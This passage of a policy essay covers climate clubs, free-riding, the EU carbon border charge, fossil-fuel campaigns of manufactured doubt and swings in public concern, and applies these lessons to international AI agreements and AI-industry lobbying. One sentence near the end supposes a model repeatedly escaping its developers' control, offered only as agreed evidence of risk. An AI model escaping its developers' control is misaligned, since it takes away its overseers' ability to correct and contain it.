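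He tested the idea on a model of the world economy with 15 regions, using data for 2011. He combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 per cent, and for each combination used a computer to search for a set of members that no region or group of regions would want to change. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all regions join | What happened with tariffs |
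| --- | --- | --- |
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions joined at low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | All regions joined at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff secured over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stayed out even at 10% |

The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply while the penalty for staying out remains the same. Regions with carbon-intensive economies joined least often. South Africa joined in 45 per cent of the cases with a tariff and India in 53 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Canada.

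Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other rich countries with a carbon price of $25. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| | No tariff, stay out | No tariff, join | 4% tariff, stay out | 4% tariff, join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of cutting emissions | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 |
| Climate damage avoided | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
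| Effect on trade | 0 | 0 | −15.6 | 36.7 |
| Total | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.6 | 35.5 |

Without the tariff, the United States gains $8.2 billion a year by staying out. With it, joining is worth $44.1 billion more than staying out. Most of that gain comes from tariffs the United States would charge on countries still outside, and this income shrinks as they join. Once every other region has joined, a 2 per cent tariff costs the United States about $10 billion a year, only a little more than the $8.2 billion it saves by staying out.

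Nordhaus also used the model to simulate the Kyoto Protocol, which he treats as a climate club without penalties. Every run started with the industrialised countries as members and ended with all of them leaving. He concluded that the protocol "was doomed from the start". But European countries kept binding targets under Kyoto until 2020, contrary to the model's prediction.

The simulations assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wants governments to amend international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the countries facing the tariffs would have to agree to the amendment. The American threats over the shipping plan suggest that they are more likely to retaliate. In 2025 the United States also put tariffs of at least 10 per cent on most of its trading partners for unrelated reasons, so a further 2 per cent might deter countries less than it would have in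 2015. Nordhaus also warns that the damage to open trade could outweigh the benefit. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, accepts that a treaty must somehow enforce participation but doubts that governments would carry out severe trade restrictions, or that other countries would regard them as legitimate. He would rather split the problem into separate, linked agreements.

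### Europe's border charge

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism is the closest thing to a climate club so far. It applies to imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). It is meant to make foreign producers face the same carbon costs as European ones. Once the EU has fully phased in the charge, if a tonne of emissions costs a European steelmaker €80 and a foreign one €20, the importer of the foreign steel would owe the €60 difference for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making it.

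A foreign government can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU by introducing its own carbon price. In November 2026 the European Commission set rules for deducting carbon prices paid abroad and explicitly included Turkey's new emissions trading system, as Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. Turkey sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, so the charge probably helped persuade it to introduce the system. Norway and Iceland will apply the charge from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026), but they needed little persuading because they already belonged to the EU's carbon market.

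The charge is a much weaker incentive than Nordhaus's tariff because it applies only to the carbon in goods that cross the border. Nordhaus gives the example of American coal-fired power stations, which a charge on exported power would hardly affect because the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to widen the charge somewhat, extending it to 417 products further down the supply chain from 2028, with an "emergency brake" for when prices spike (Silva 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). Even a wider charge would not cover the coal that India burns to light its own homes. China and India also object that the charge is protectionist.

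The EU created its carbon border charge to replace the free permits that had protected its heavy industry from competitors with lower carbon costs (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). Without some protection, politicians would have found it hard to make steelmakers pay the full carbon price. So the measure that most resembles a cure for free-riding between countries is also part of a bargain between European governments and industry.

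### The case against free-riding

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that bargains of this kind explain climate policy better than free-riding does. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials, and found the evidence for free-riding weak given how widely people believe in it. Governments, they report, adopted climate policies whatever other countries did, and whether or not a treaty was in force. If governments worried mainly about free riders, we would expect them to match what others did and to do little without a treaty to hold others to their promises.

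Many countries have adopted climate policies or stayed in climate agreements when others did not. Finland, Norway and Sweden taxed carbon by 1991, before there was a climate convention. The EU, Japan and Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002, the year after the United States had rejected it. When the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, no other country followed.

Countries have also changed their climate policies when little had changed abroad. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later, after an election in which the winning side had campaigned on electricity bills. American membership of the Paris Agreement has changed with the party in the White House. China's pledges gradually grew stronger over the same period, so the American reversals are hard to explain as a response to China.

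In this account, climate policy creates winners and losers within each country, and a government's policy depends on which group has more power. The losers are easier to organise because they know who they are. Coal miners know their jobs are at risk, but people who would be spared a flood in 2060 don't know that they will benefit. Coal and oil companies could also pay for campaigns against the science. Even the US Senate's complaint about free riders fits this account, because Robert Byrd, who led it, represented West Virginia, a coal state.

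### What the replies establish

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that Aklin and Mildenberger tested predictions the standard theory does not make. Free-riding models do not generally imply that countries will match one another's efforts, or that they will do nothing without a treaty.

The models by Nordhaus and Harstad support this. In Nordhaus's model, a selfish country still sets a carbon price to limit the damage to itself. In Harstad's, a country outside the treaty makes the same choice whatever the members do. A government that acted alone in 1991 and did not respond to the American departure in 2001 would fit either model, provided it did little. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) titled their reply *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. The title is fair in one sense, because a theory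 compatible with so many kinds of behaviour is difficult to confirm as well as to refute.

A better test of free-riding might be how much countries do to cut emissions. EU emissions permits averaged more than €60 a tonne every year from 2022 to 2025. The EU produces a little over a sixth of the world's output, so by Nordhaus's rule, a selfish EU would choose that price only if a tonne of carbon dioxide did about €350 of damage worldwide. His own range for that damage went up to $100, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate was $190. So the EU seems to do more than free-riding predicts, even allowing for the emissions its price doesn't cover and the free permits many factories received. But most of the world's emissions carry no carbon price, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

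Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries were more likely to pass climate laws after others had done so. The paper counted the laws passed by 199 countries and the EU since 1990. When the number passed elsewhere doubled, a country's chance of passing one the following year was about 19 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of roughly one in three. Ratings of how strict countries' policies were showed a similar pattern. Many models imply the opposite, that a country should ease off when others act, because they assume further effort is worth less the more other countries do.

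If countries offset one another's efforts, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump won the US presidency in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden won it in 2020. Melnick found no clear change after 2016. After 2020, a country's chance of passing a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of around 12 per cent. Other events might explain some of this rise. The data covered roughly four years on each side of the 2020 election, including a pandemic, and China, Japan and South Korea had all announced plans for net-zero emissions in the weeks before Biden won. The rise remained after Melnick adjusted for such events, but he claims only a correlation for the overall pattern between countries.

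His own explanation is that countries learn from each other. When one government invests heavily in clean energy, others infer that it expects the investment to pay, and they become more willing to try it. Free-riding may still occur, but learning can outweigh it. Learning also complicates the domestic explanation, because it means governments do respond to what happens abroad.

In *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, Houser, Larsen and Greenstone measured each country's pledged cuts against earlier projections of its emissions. They found that the rest of the world had pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 times as much as the United States, and they suggest that American pledges may unlock pledges elsewhere. The ratio alone is weak evidence for that, because other countries together emit about seven times as much as the United States. They would have pledged about seven times as much if every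 country had promised the same proportional cut regardless of what others did. Houser and colleagues also acknowledge that pledging a cut is not the same as making it.

Domestic conflict seems to explain the timing of climate policy, and the differences between similar countries, better than free-riding does. Free-riding remains a good explanation of why so few governments went much further than their own interests required. The two causes are hard to separate in industries that compete with foreign producers. A steelmaker that opposes a carbon tax is a domestic loser from the policy, but it loses more because its foreign rivals do not pay the tax. For this reason, Sweden's early carbon tax soon had a much lower rate for industry than for households.

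### Two or three states, and a prize

Harstad did not write about AI, but the free-riding model at first seems encouraging for an AI agreement. If only the United States and China, and perhaps one other state, could build the most dangerous systems, the agreement would need no more than three members, which is the model's limit. Each member would know that leaving might end the agreement, and if there were only two, each would have a positive reason to stay, as the first table shows.

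The model also suggests that AI negotiators should not copy the Paris Agreement. Modest pledges work better for climate because they bring in many more countries whose emissions matter, but if only three states matter for AI, there are no others to bring in. With a weight of 0.1, three members would each cut 0.2*c*/*b*, for a total of 0.6*c*/*b*, a tenth of what the same three would achieve by bargaining over a common limit. By this reasoning, the New Delhi declaration's many signatories add little unless many of them can build advanced models. If more countries learn to build them, the case for a broad agreement gets stronger, but a deep agreement also becomes harder to reach.

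But a country that leaves Harstad's treaty gains only what it saves on its own cuts. Suppose that leaving an AI agreement also brought a lead worth *R*, perhaps because a state could train a powerful model before its rivals noticed. With *b* and *c* set to 1, staying in a group of two is worth 0.5 more than leaving, so a lead worth more than 0.5 would break up the pair. Any lead at all would break up a group of three, because its members are already indifferent between staying and leaving. Few people who take AI seriously think the lead is worth so little, although the risk of losing control of the system would reduce its value, as the earlier comparison of race payoffs showed.

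A club with trade penalties would probably not stop countries from free-riding. In Nordhaus's model, tariffs worked when membership required a fairly small sacrifice but failed when it required a large one, and giving up a chance of dominance in AI would be a large one. Penalties might deter smaller countries from hosting laboratories that move to escape the rules. They are less likely to keep the United States or China to their commitments, since both would have to help impose the penalties.

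If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, the more important question is who within the United States and China would lose from a limit on AI. In the United States, the losses would fall on AI developers, chip companies and their investors, who are few, rich and well organised. The benefit, a lower chance of disaster, would be spread over everyone, including foreigners who cannot vote there. Companies that oppose regulation often say that China will not stop, and American opponents of Kyoto made a similar argument. The concern may be sincere and, with AI, correct, but a Chinese promise to stop would not remove the companies' other reasons for objecting.

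If domestic conflict causes weak commitments, it would be a mistake to work only on treaty design. Governments might have to compensate some of those who lose from limits on AI, or help build industries that profit from safety, just as solar subsidies created companies with an interest in climate policy. They would also have to expect a new administration to reverse what its predecessor signed. But a country whose domestic politics favoured limits might adopt them without waiting for a treaty, as Finland did with its carbon tax.

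Melnick's reasoning suggests that if the first country to restrict advanced AI continued to prosper, other governments would become less afraid of doing the same. But they could equally well become more afraid if they saw a country ignore the risks and grow rich.

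## Manufactured doubt and how much it delayed

Some companies that stood to lose from climate policy told the public that nobody knew whether people were warming the planet, even though their own scientists had told them otherwise. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort to make a finding look less certain than its organisers know it to be. Supporters of an AI agreement should prepare for similar campaigns if manufactured doubt caused much of the delay on climate, but exposing them will achieve less than critics of these campaigns hope if domestic groups that stood to lose would have blocked climate policy anyway.

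### The Global Climate Coalition

In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, set up the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory cuts in emissions. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the group's history from tax filings, congressional testimony, press reports and interviews. The coalition grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up nearly half its members on average. Its tax filings, which start in 1994, show total spending of only $8.3 million.

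By September 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments: the science was uncertain, cuts would damage the economy, and developing countries would have to act too. At Rio in 1992 it insisted that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle thinks this was meant to rule out binding limits, since developing countries would never agree. When the final convention contained no binding limits, the coalition urged the Senate to approve it. The coalition was the industry's main lobby, so its support makes the lack of opposition in the Senate that year less surprising.

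The coalition also promoted scientists who rejected the mainstream view, including Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer, who appeared at its press conference the day before the IPCC presented its 1992 assessment. It is unclear whether the coalition paid them, though a funding application from Singer survives.

In December 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The same month, the coalition's own scientists told it in an internal paper that virtually all the contrarians' scientific arguments were false, but it kept using them. It also joined critics in publicly accusing Ben Santer, lead author of the relevant IPCC chapter, of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. Governments, the most important audience for this attack, still endorsed the IPCC report in July 1996, and BP left the coalition that October.

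### The American Petroleum Institute's plan

In April 1998, four months after the Kyoto conference, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, circulated a draft campaign plan, the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998). It listed contributors from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern and several free-market groups. It defined "victory" as the point when average citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, and supporters of Kyoto seemed out of touch with reality.

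They planned to recruit five scientists not already known for taking part in the debate, brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets, and supply schools with teaching materials. The most expensive item was a $5 million "data center" that would offer Congress and journalists an alternative to the IPCC. The plan leaked almost at once, and the Congressional Record (1998) shows a member of the House denouncing it on 27 April. The leaked draft does not prove that anyone carried out the plan as written, but the plan had precedents, such as a 1991 strategy by coal companies and utilities to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee.

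The plan is also less clear evidence of deceit than people usually assume. The people who wrote it told one another, in a private document, that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing or whether humans had any influence on it. Some of them probably believed this. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) points out that opponents of climate action included people who strongly disliked regulation on ideological grounds as well as companies protecting their markets. Exxon has less of an excuse because it had its own climate scientists.

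### What Exxon's scientists wrote

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared what Exxon, Mobil and the company they formed in 1999 had written for different readers. They classified 187 documents by whether each acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by humans. The documents included 32 internal ones, 72 peer-reviewed publications and 36 *New York Times* "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion articles).

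"Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)" treated doubts about whether the world was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubts about whether humans were the cause as reasonable until 1995, because that was when the IPCC first reached each conclusion. Among the company's documents that took a position, 83 per cent of peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 per cent of advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

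Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* describes a reply that Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice-president for research, published in the same journal. He objected that the researchers had used Mobil's advertisements from before the merger to show that Exxon was inconsistent, and that Greenpeace had chosen the sample. The first objection is serious, because Mobil was then a competitor and its disagreement with Exxon's scientists would not make Exxon inconsistent.

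Supran and Oreskes answered with a search that found 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 28 (72 per cent) expressed doubt. They also found that Mobil had done its own mainstream climate research before the merger, and that the merged company continued to advertise doubt. This answers most of Swarup's criticism. A remaining weakness is that only 20 internal documents took a position, and only four of those came from the same years as the advertisements, so the comparison is mostly between what Exxon's scientists wrote earlier and what the companies told the public later. The gap hardly helps the company, because the evidence for warming had grown stronger in the meantime, but the comparison does not show what executives believed when they approved a particular advertisement.

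The same pair worked with a climate scientist on a second study, published in 2023, that tested how good Exxon's science was. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, found 16 temperature projections in company documents and papers from 1977 to 2003 and compared them with what happened. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on whether one counts each projection or each graph and whether one corrects for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels. They also gave each projection a skill score:

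skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error from assuming no warming)

If the world warmed by 0.20°C a decade and a projection was for 0.25°C, for example, the error would be 0.05°C. A forecast of no warming would be off by 0.20°C, four times as much, so the projection would score 75 per cent. The projections that Exxon's own scientists modelled averaged 72 per cent. Those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

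Exxon's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had led to any significant warming. Nobody in the 1980s could have known how accurate the projections would be, and an internal Exxon document from 1982 correctly said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming. But Exxon's scientists expected about as much warming as academics did, so the company had no private reason to be less certain than everyone else.

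### Studies that counted only the costs

Doubt about the cost of climate policy may have been more useful to the petroleum industry than doubt about the science. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) describes a group of economists, most of them at the consulting firm Charles River Associates, whom the industry hired repeatedly from 1991. Their first report for the American Petroleum Institute estimated that cutting emissions by 20 per cent would need a carbon tax of $200 a ton and would leave American output 1.7 per cent lower in 2020.

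Neither figure was outlandish. The US Department of Energy put the necessary tax at $500 that same year. Politicians rarely described the loss of output as a delay, but if the economy grew by 2.5 per cent a year, losing 1.7 per cent of output by 2020 would mean that Americans reached a given level of income about eight months late.

The later studies show how a model could produce a high cost. For their 1997 report on the proposed Kyoto treaty, the economists assumed that countries would cut emissions mainly by using less energy, and calculated how far prices would have to rise to make people do so. They allowed for a carbon-free energy source, but assumed that it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much in a more optimistic case. These assumptions led to a price of $430 to $580 per ton of carbon by 2030, or roughly $120 to $160 per ton of carbon dioxide.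 The economists put no value on avoided warming or cleaner air, so any policy they examined was bound to look like a loss.

One of the economists, Paul Bernstein, still thinks the cost estimates were sound but regrets that he could not tell "the whole story". He told Franta that the API probably knew the models would give it the result it wanted. He also says the work was not entirely outside the mainstream, and the economist Wagner, in *Is it economists' fault?*, sees real biases in the wider field. The deception was more in how people used the studies than in the studies themselves. In a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, an API executive cited Charles River Associates as "an economics research organization" and did not mention that the API had paid for the report.

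Politicians cited these numbers for a quarter of a century. Chuck Hagel quoted them to support his 1997 resolution against a treaty like Kyoto. Opponents used new numbers against emissions-trading bills in 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2009. President Trump cited a study by some of the same economists when he announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

### Newspapers and lobbyists

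Journalists helped to spread doubt without being paid to, because they had learned to report both sides. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) studied coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It examined 636 articles, according to SpaceDaily. *Warmed Over Facts* (The Indypendent, 2007) reports that about 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that they were not.

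They also found that 78 per cent of the coverage of what to do about warming was balanced, but their criticism of this coverage is less convincing. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objects that they treated whether governments should impose mandatory cuts as a question scientists could settle, when it is a political one. Newspaper readers should hear from both sides about a carbon tax.

Lobbying is easier to count. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, counted more than $2 billion in spending on lobbying the US Congress over climate legislation between 2000 and 2016, about $120 million a year and 3.9 per cent of all federal lobbying spending. Industries that produce or use fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one, according to DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Industry Outspent Environmentalists and Renewables by 10:1 on Climate Lobbying* (2018).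 But the biggest spenders sometimes lobbied for climate bills, so the total is a better measure of how much companies cared about the outcome than of how much they opposed legislation. Most lobbying also doesn't involve casting doubt on science.

### Did any of it change the outcome?

The people who ran the campaigns disagreed about how well they worked. The coalition's public relations firm boasted that it had turned the tide of press coverage and helped persuade the Clinton administration to rely on voluntary measures. The API's planners complained in 1998 that industry had "ceded the science" and fought only on economics, while the public had been highly receptive to Clinton's plans. Both had a financial motive, since the firm wanted new clients and the planners wanted money for a campaign that would be unnecessary if earlier ones had succeeded.

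The planners had some evidence that doubt could work. In a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58 per cent said they were more likely to oppose Kyoto after hearing that some scientists thought there was too little evidence of long-term, human-caused climate change. But the question presented only the doubters' view, while the public also heard the opposing one. Inkstain cites polls showing that Americans largely accepted the science despite coverage that presented both sides.

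The effect on votes is also uncertain. The Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution unanimously in July 1997. The industry's largest advertising campaign against the treaty, which cost $13 million, began that September, so it cannot have caused the vote. Lobbying may have contributed. The coalition's chief executive said it had met members of Congress every week and helped the two senators find supporters, and the resolution's two conditions closely matched arguments the coalition had been making since 1990. But a senator from a coal state would have known without lobbying that China was exempt and that his constituents would pay more for electricity, and a campaign of this size can hardly explain a unanimous vote.

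After the vote, the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign against Kyoto, but its members were not interested because they thought the Senate was already a sufficient barrier. In 2001, an American official's talking points for a meeting with the coalition included the statement that President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". This is some evidence of influence, though officials often flatter lobbyists.

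Later events suggest that doubt about the science was not the main obstacle. Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* reports that by 2005 and 2006, false balance had largely disappeared from the newspapers that Boykoff and Boykoff had studied. Climate bills still failed in 2008 and 2010, when opponents talked mainly about jobs and energy prices. In the best estimate of lobbying's effect on the 2010 bill, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode calculated in 2019 that it had reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. That is a substantial effect, but the bill could easily have failed without the lobbying.

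Manufactured doubt may have had more effect through the political parties. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that the effects of warming had begun, but by 2008 Democrats were more than 30 percentage points more likely to say so. The campaigns gave Republican politicians and broadcasters arguments to use. However, the parties were moving apart on many issues over those years, and Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, had become the best-known advocate of climate action. The effects of the campaigns and of partisanship are hard to separate, because people look for reasons to believe what their party says, and paid campaigns make those reasons easier to find.

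Even if the campaign against Kyoto was what kept the United States out, its direct effect on the climate would have been small. The protocol would have required the United States to cut emissions to 7 per cent below 1990 levels, and its actual emissions from 2008 to 2012 were about 6 per cent above them. Meeting the target would have avoided roughly 4 billion tonnes of emissions over those five years, or about 0.002°C of warming. The delay would have done more harm indirectly. If the United States had joined, solar power might have become cheap sooner and China would have had one less reason to refuse a target, though nobody knows how many years that would have saved.

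### Countries with less organised doubt

If manufactured doubt were the main cause of weak policy, countries with little of it should have done much better, and some did. The European Union's greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 were more than a third below their 1990 level, while American emissions were only a few per cent lower. But the EU also benefited from the collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries, and the American population grew much faster.

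Japan and Norway had fairly little organised denial and did less well than the EU. Japan's emissions fell by about 15 per cent over the same period, and it refused a second Kyoto target. Norway's fell by less than 10 per cent despite its early carbon tax. It remained one of the world's largest exporters of oil and gas, and its politicians could fully accept climate science and still want the revenue.

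China and India refused binding limits because they were poor and needed energy. The comparison is also imperfect because the countries were not independent of one another. The Global Climate Coalition sent 25 people to the Berlin conference in 1995, and whatever it did to weaken the treaties affected every country that joined them.

The evidence suggests that doubt about the science was a secondary cause of delay, and that inflated cost estimates probably did more harm. Cheap fuel, coal jobs and the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties would have made a strong treaty unlikely in the 1990s even without any campaign. Doubt probably mattered most in the United States after 2000, when several bills came close enough to passing that a modest influence could have decided the result.

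### Money and doubt in AI politics

The AI industry already spends far more on politics than the coalition did. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. The coalition's recorded spending and the $13 million campaign against Kyoto together come to about $21 million, or perhaps $43 million at 2025 prices. But AI companies are not united. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

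The industry can make much of its case against regulation while accepting that AI is dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency for powerful models in Senate testimony in 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. Opponents of state laws warn of conflicting rules, lost investment and Chinese competition. These arguments match the coalition's second and third, about cost and about countries that do not act, which served it better than its first. Studies of the cost of AI regulation therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as claims that the risk is imaginary, particularly if the studies leave out the cost of an accident.

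Some people say the risk from AI is speculative. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Meta had a commercial interest in light regulation, but LeCun has argued this openly for years, and many researchers share at least some of his scepticism. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave about a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and well over a third gave at least 10 per cent. By 1995 the disagreement among climate scientists was mostly about how much the world would warm, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether there will be a catastrophe at all. A company can point to that disagreement without making anything up.

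AI companies have themselves warned of the technology's dangers, which is the clearest difference from climate. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No oil executive said anything comparable about fossil fuels in the 1990s. Critics reply that such warnings make the products sound powerful, and that the resulting rules would burden smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it.

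The charge of hype is weaker than the charge of self-interest. Altman was warning about superhuman AI in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the dangers. But a company can sincerely believe a warning and still propose rules that favour its own interests, so its proposals still need checking.

### Telling manufactured doubt from honest doubt

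The table shows, for each case above, whether the people making the claim privately had good reason to think it false. This is a better test of manufactured doubt than the amount of money behind the claim, since companies also pay for accurate research.

| Case | What is known about private views | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exxon's 1982 document on the lack of clear warming | It matched the published science at the time | Honest doubt |
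| Global Climate Coalition after December 1995 | Its own scientists had rejected the arguments it was using | Manufactured doubt |
| Free-market groups in the API's 1998 plan | They expressed the same doubts in private | Organised, but possibly sincere |
| Charles River Associates' cost studies | Bernstein trusted the costs but knew the benefits were missing | Defensible estimates, misleadingly promoted |
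| LeCun on AI catastrophe | Nothing public suggests he privately thinks otherwise | Honest doubt |

The same test applies to warnings about AI. If a laboratory's internal messages showed that its leaders did not believe their own warnings of extinction but found them useful for marketing, those warnings would be as dishonest as Exxon's advertisements.

How people respond to new evidence also helps to distinguish honest doubt from manufactured doubt. Supran and Oreskes treated doubt about a question as reasonable until the IPCC had settled it and as misleading afterwards. AI has no equivalent cutoff dates yet, but sceptics and worried researchers could agree in advance on what would change their minds, such as a model that repeatedly escaped its developers' control under realistic conditions. It would then be harder to take seriously anyone who rejected the agreed evidence when it arrived,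 or who kept raising the alarm after the agreed tests had found nothing.

The main weakness of a test based on private knowledge is that outsiders usually get the documents too late. Exxon's scientists were warning executives by 1977, but journalists did not publish the internal records until 2015. California tried to shorten that delay for AI with SB 53, signed in September 2025. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It also forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless they made the statements reasonably and in good faith. An international agreement could include similar duties.

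A treaty that relied on safety tests would need inspectors more than the climate treaties did. The tests are still imprecise, so a company that wanted to dispute an unwelcome result would have plenty of real uncertainty to exaggerate. Inspectors would need to see the company's own test results as well as what it reported to them.

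## How public concern about climate rose, and what it changed

Climate has been a political issue since 1988, long enough to check whether public concern grew with the harm and whether governments' commitments grew with concern. Many people expect that as a danger does more harm, voters will notice and governments will eventually accept duties they had refused. If climate policy worked like this, doubt campaigns could only delay those commitments, and AI negotiators could reasonably wait for public concern to grow.

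### Belief, worry and priority

Polls measure three things that people often confuse. Belief is whether people think warming is real. Worry is how much it troubles them. Priority is how it ranks against other issues, which is roughly its salience.

| What Americans say about global warming | Early figure | Recent figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is happening | 71% (2008) | 68% (2026) |
| I worry about it a great deal | 35% (1989) | 44% (2026) |
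| It will threaten me or my way of life in my lifetime | 25% (1997) | 45% (2026) |
| It is very important to my vote (registered voters) | 32% (2014) | 35% (2025) |

The figures on belief and voting come from surveys by George Mason and Yale universities. The recent ones are from George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) and EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*. The other two rows come from Gallup polls, with the latest results in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

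Most Americans already believed in warming in 2008, so a lack of belief can't explain much of what happened afterwards. But voters give climate low priority. In April 2022, registered voters ranked global warming 24th out of 29 issues (Sternberg, 2022, *‘Policy problem from hell’ takes a back seat in midterm elections*). That October, The Dallas Express reported that 26 per cent of voters had told Gallup climate change was extremely important to their vote, making it the least influential issue in the poll.

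### Peaks and falls since 1988

In June 1988, during a severe drought, James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. The share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 39 per cent in 1986 to 58 per cent by September 1988, according to a review of polls by Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers (2007). A year later, about a third of Americans worried a great deal about global warming.

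Worry then rose and fell several times. It fell below 30 per cent in the late 1990s, reached 40 per cent in 2000 and was down to 26 per cent by 2004. It peaked again at 41 per cent in 2007, dropped to 25 per cent in 2011 and jumped to 45 per cent in 2017. Since then it has stayed between 39 and 46 per cent.

Britain has a better measure of priority, because the polling company Ipsos asks people to name the most important issues facing the country without showing them a list. In July 1989, just after the Green Party won 15 per cent of the British vote in a European election, 35 per cent named pollution or the environment. The figure did not reach that level again until November 2021, when Britain hosted the climate conference in Glasgow and a record 40 per cent named the issue. Within a year the figure had fallen by more than half, as energy bills rose sharply.

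Australian opinion swung even more. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, asks Australians whether global warming is a serious and pressing problem that justifies action now even at significant cost. The share who agreed fell from 68 per cent in 2006 to 36 per cent in 2012, recovered to 61 per cent in 2019 and slipped to 51 per cent in 2025.

Americans worried less about climate change in 2011 than in 1989, although the world was about a third of a degree hotter. Worry has risen over the period as a whole, so growing harm may have had some effect, but it does not explain the peaks and falls along the way.

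### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs expected something like this before climate was an issue at all. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that public attention to many domestic problems goes through five stages:

1. The problem is already bad and experts are alarmed, but the public takes little interest.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
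3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines, because some people are discouraged, others feel threatened and the rest are bored.
5. Another issue takes over. Attention returns now and then, and the agencies and laws created during the excitement remain.

Downs thought public interest in the environment would decline more slowly than interest in most other problems, partly because pollution is visible and threatens nearly everyone. Carbon dioxide is invisible, so this reasoning applies less well to climate.

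American worry about climate fit Downs's theory fairly well until 2011. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* helped alarm the public in 2006, Congress argued about the price of a climate bill, and then interest collapsed. But by 2017 worry was higher than before, and it has stayed high for nearly a decade, which the theory does not predict.

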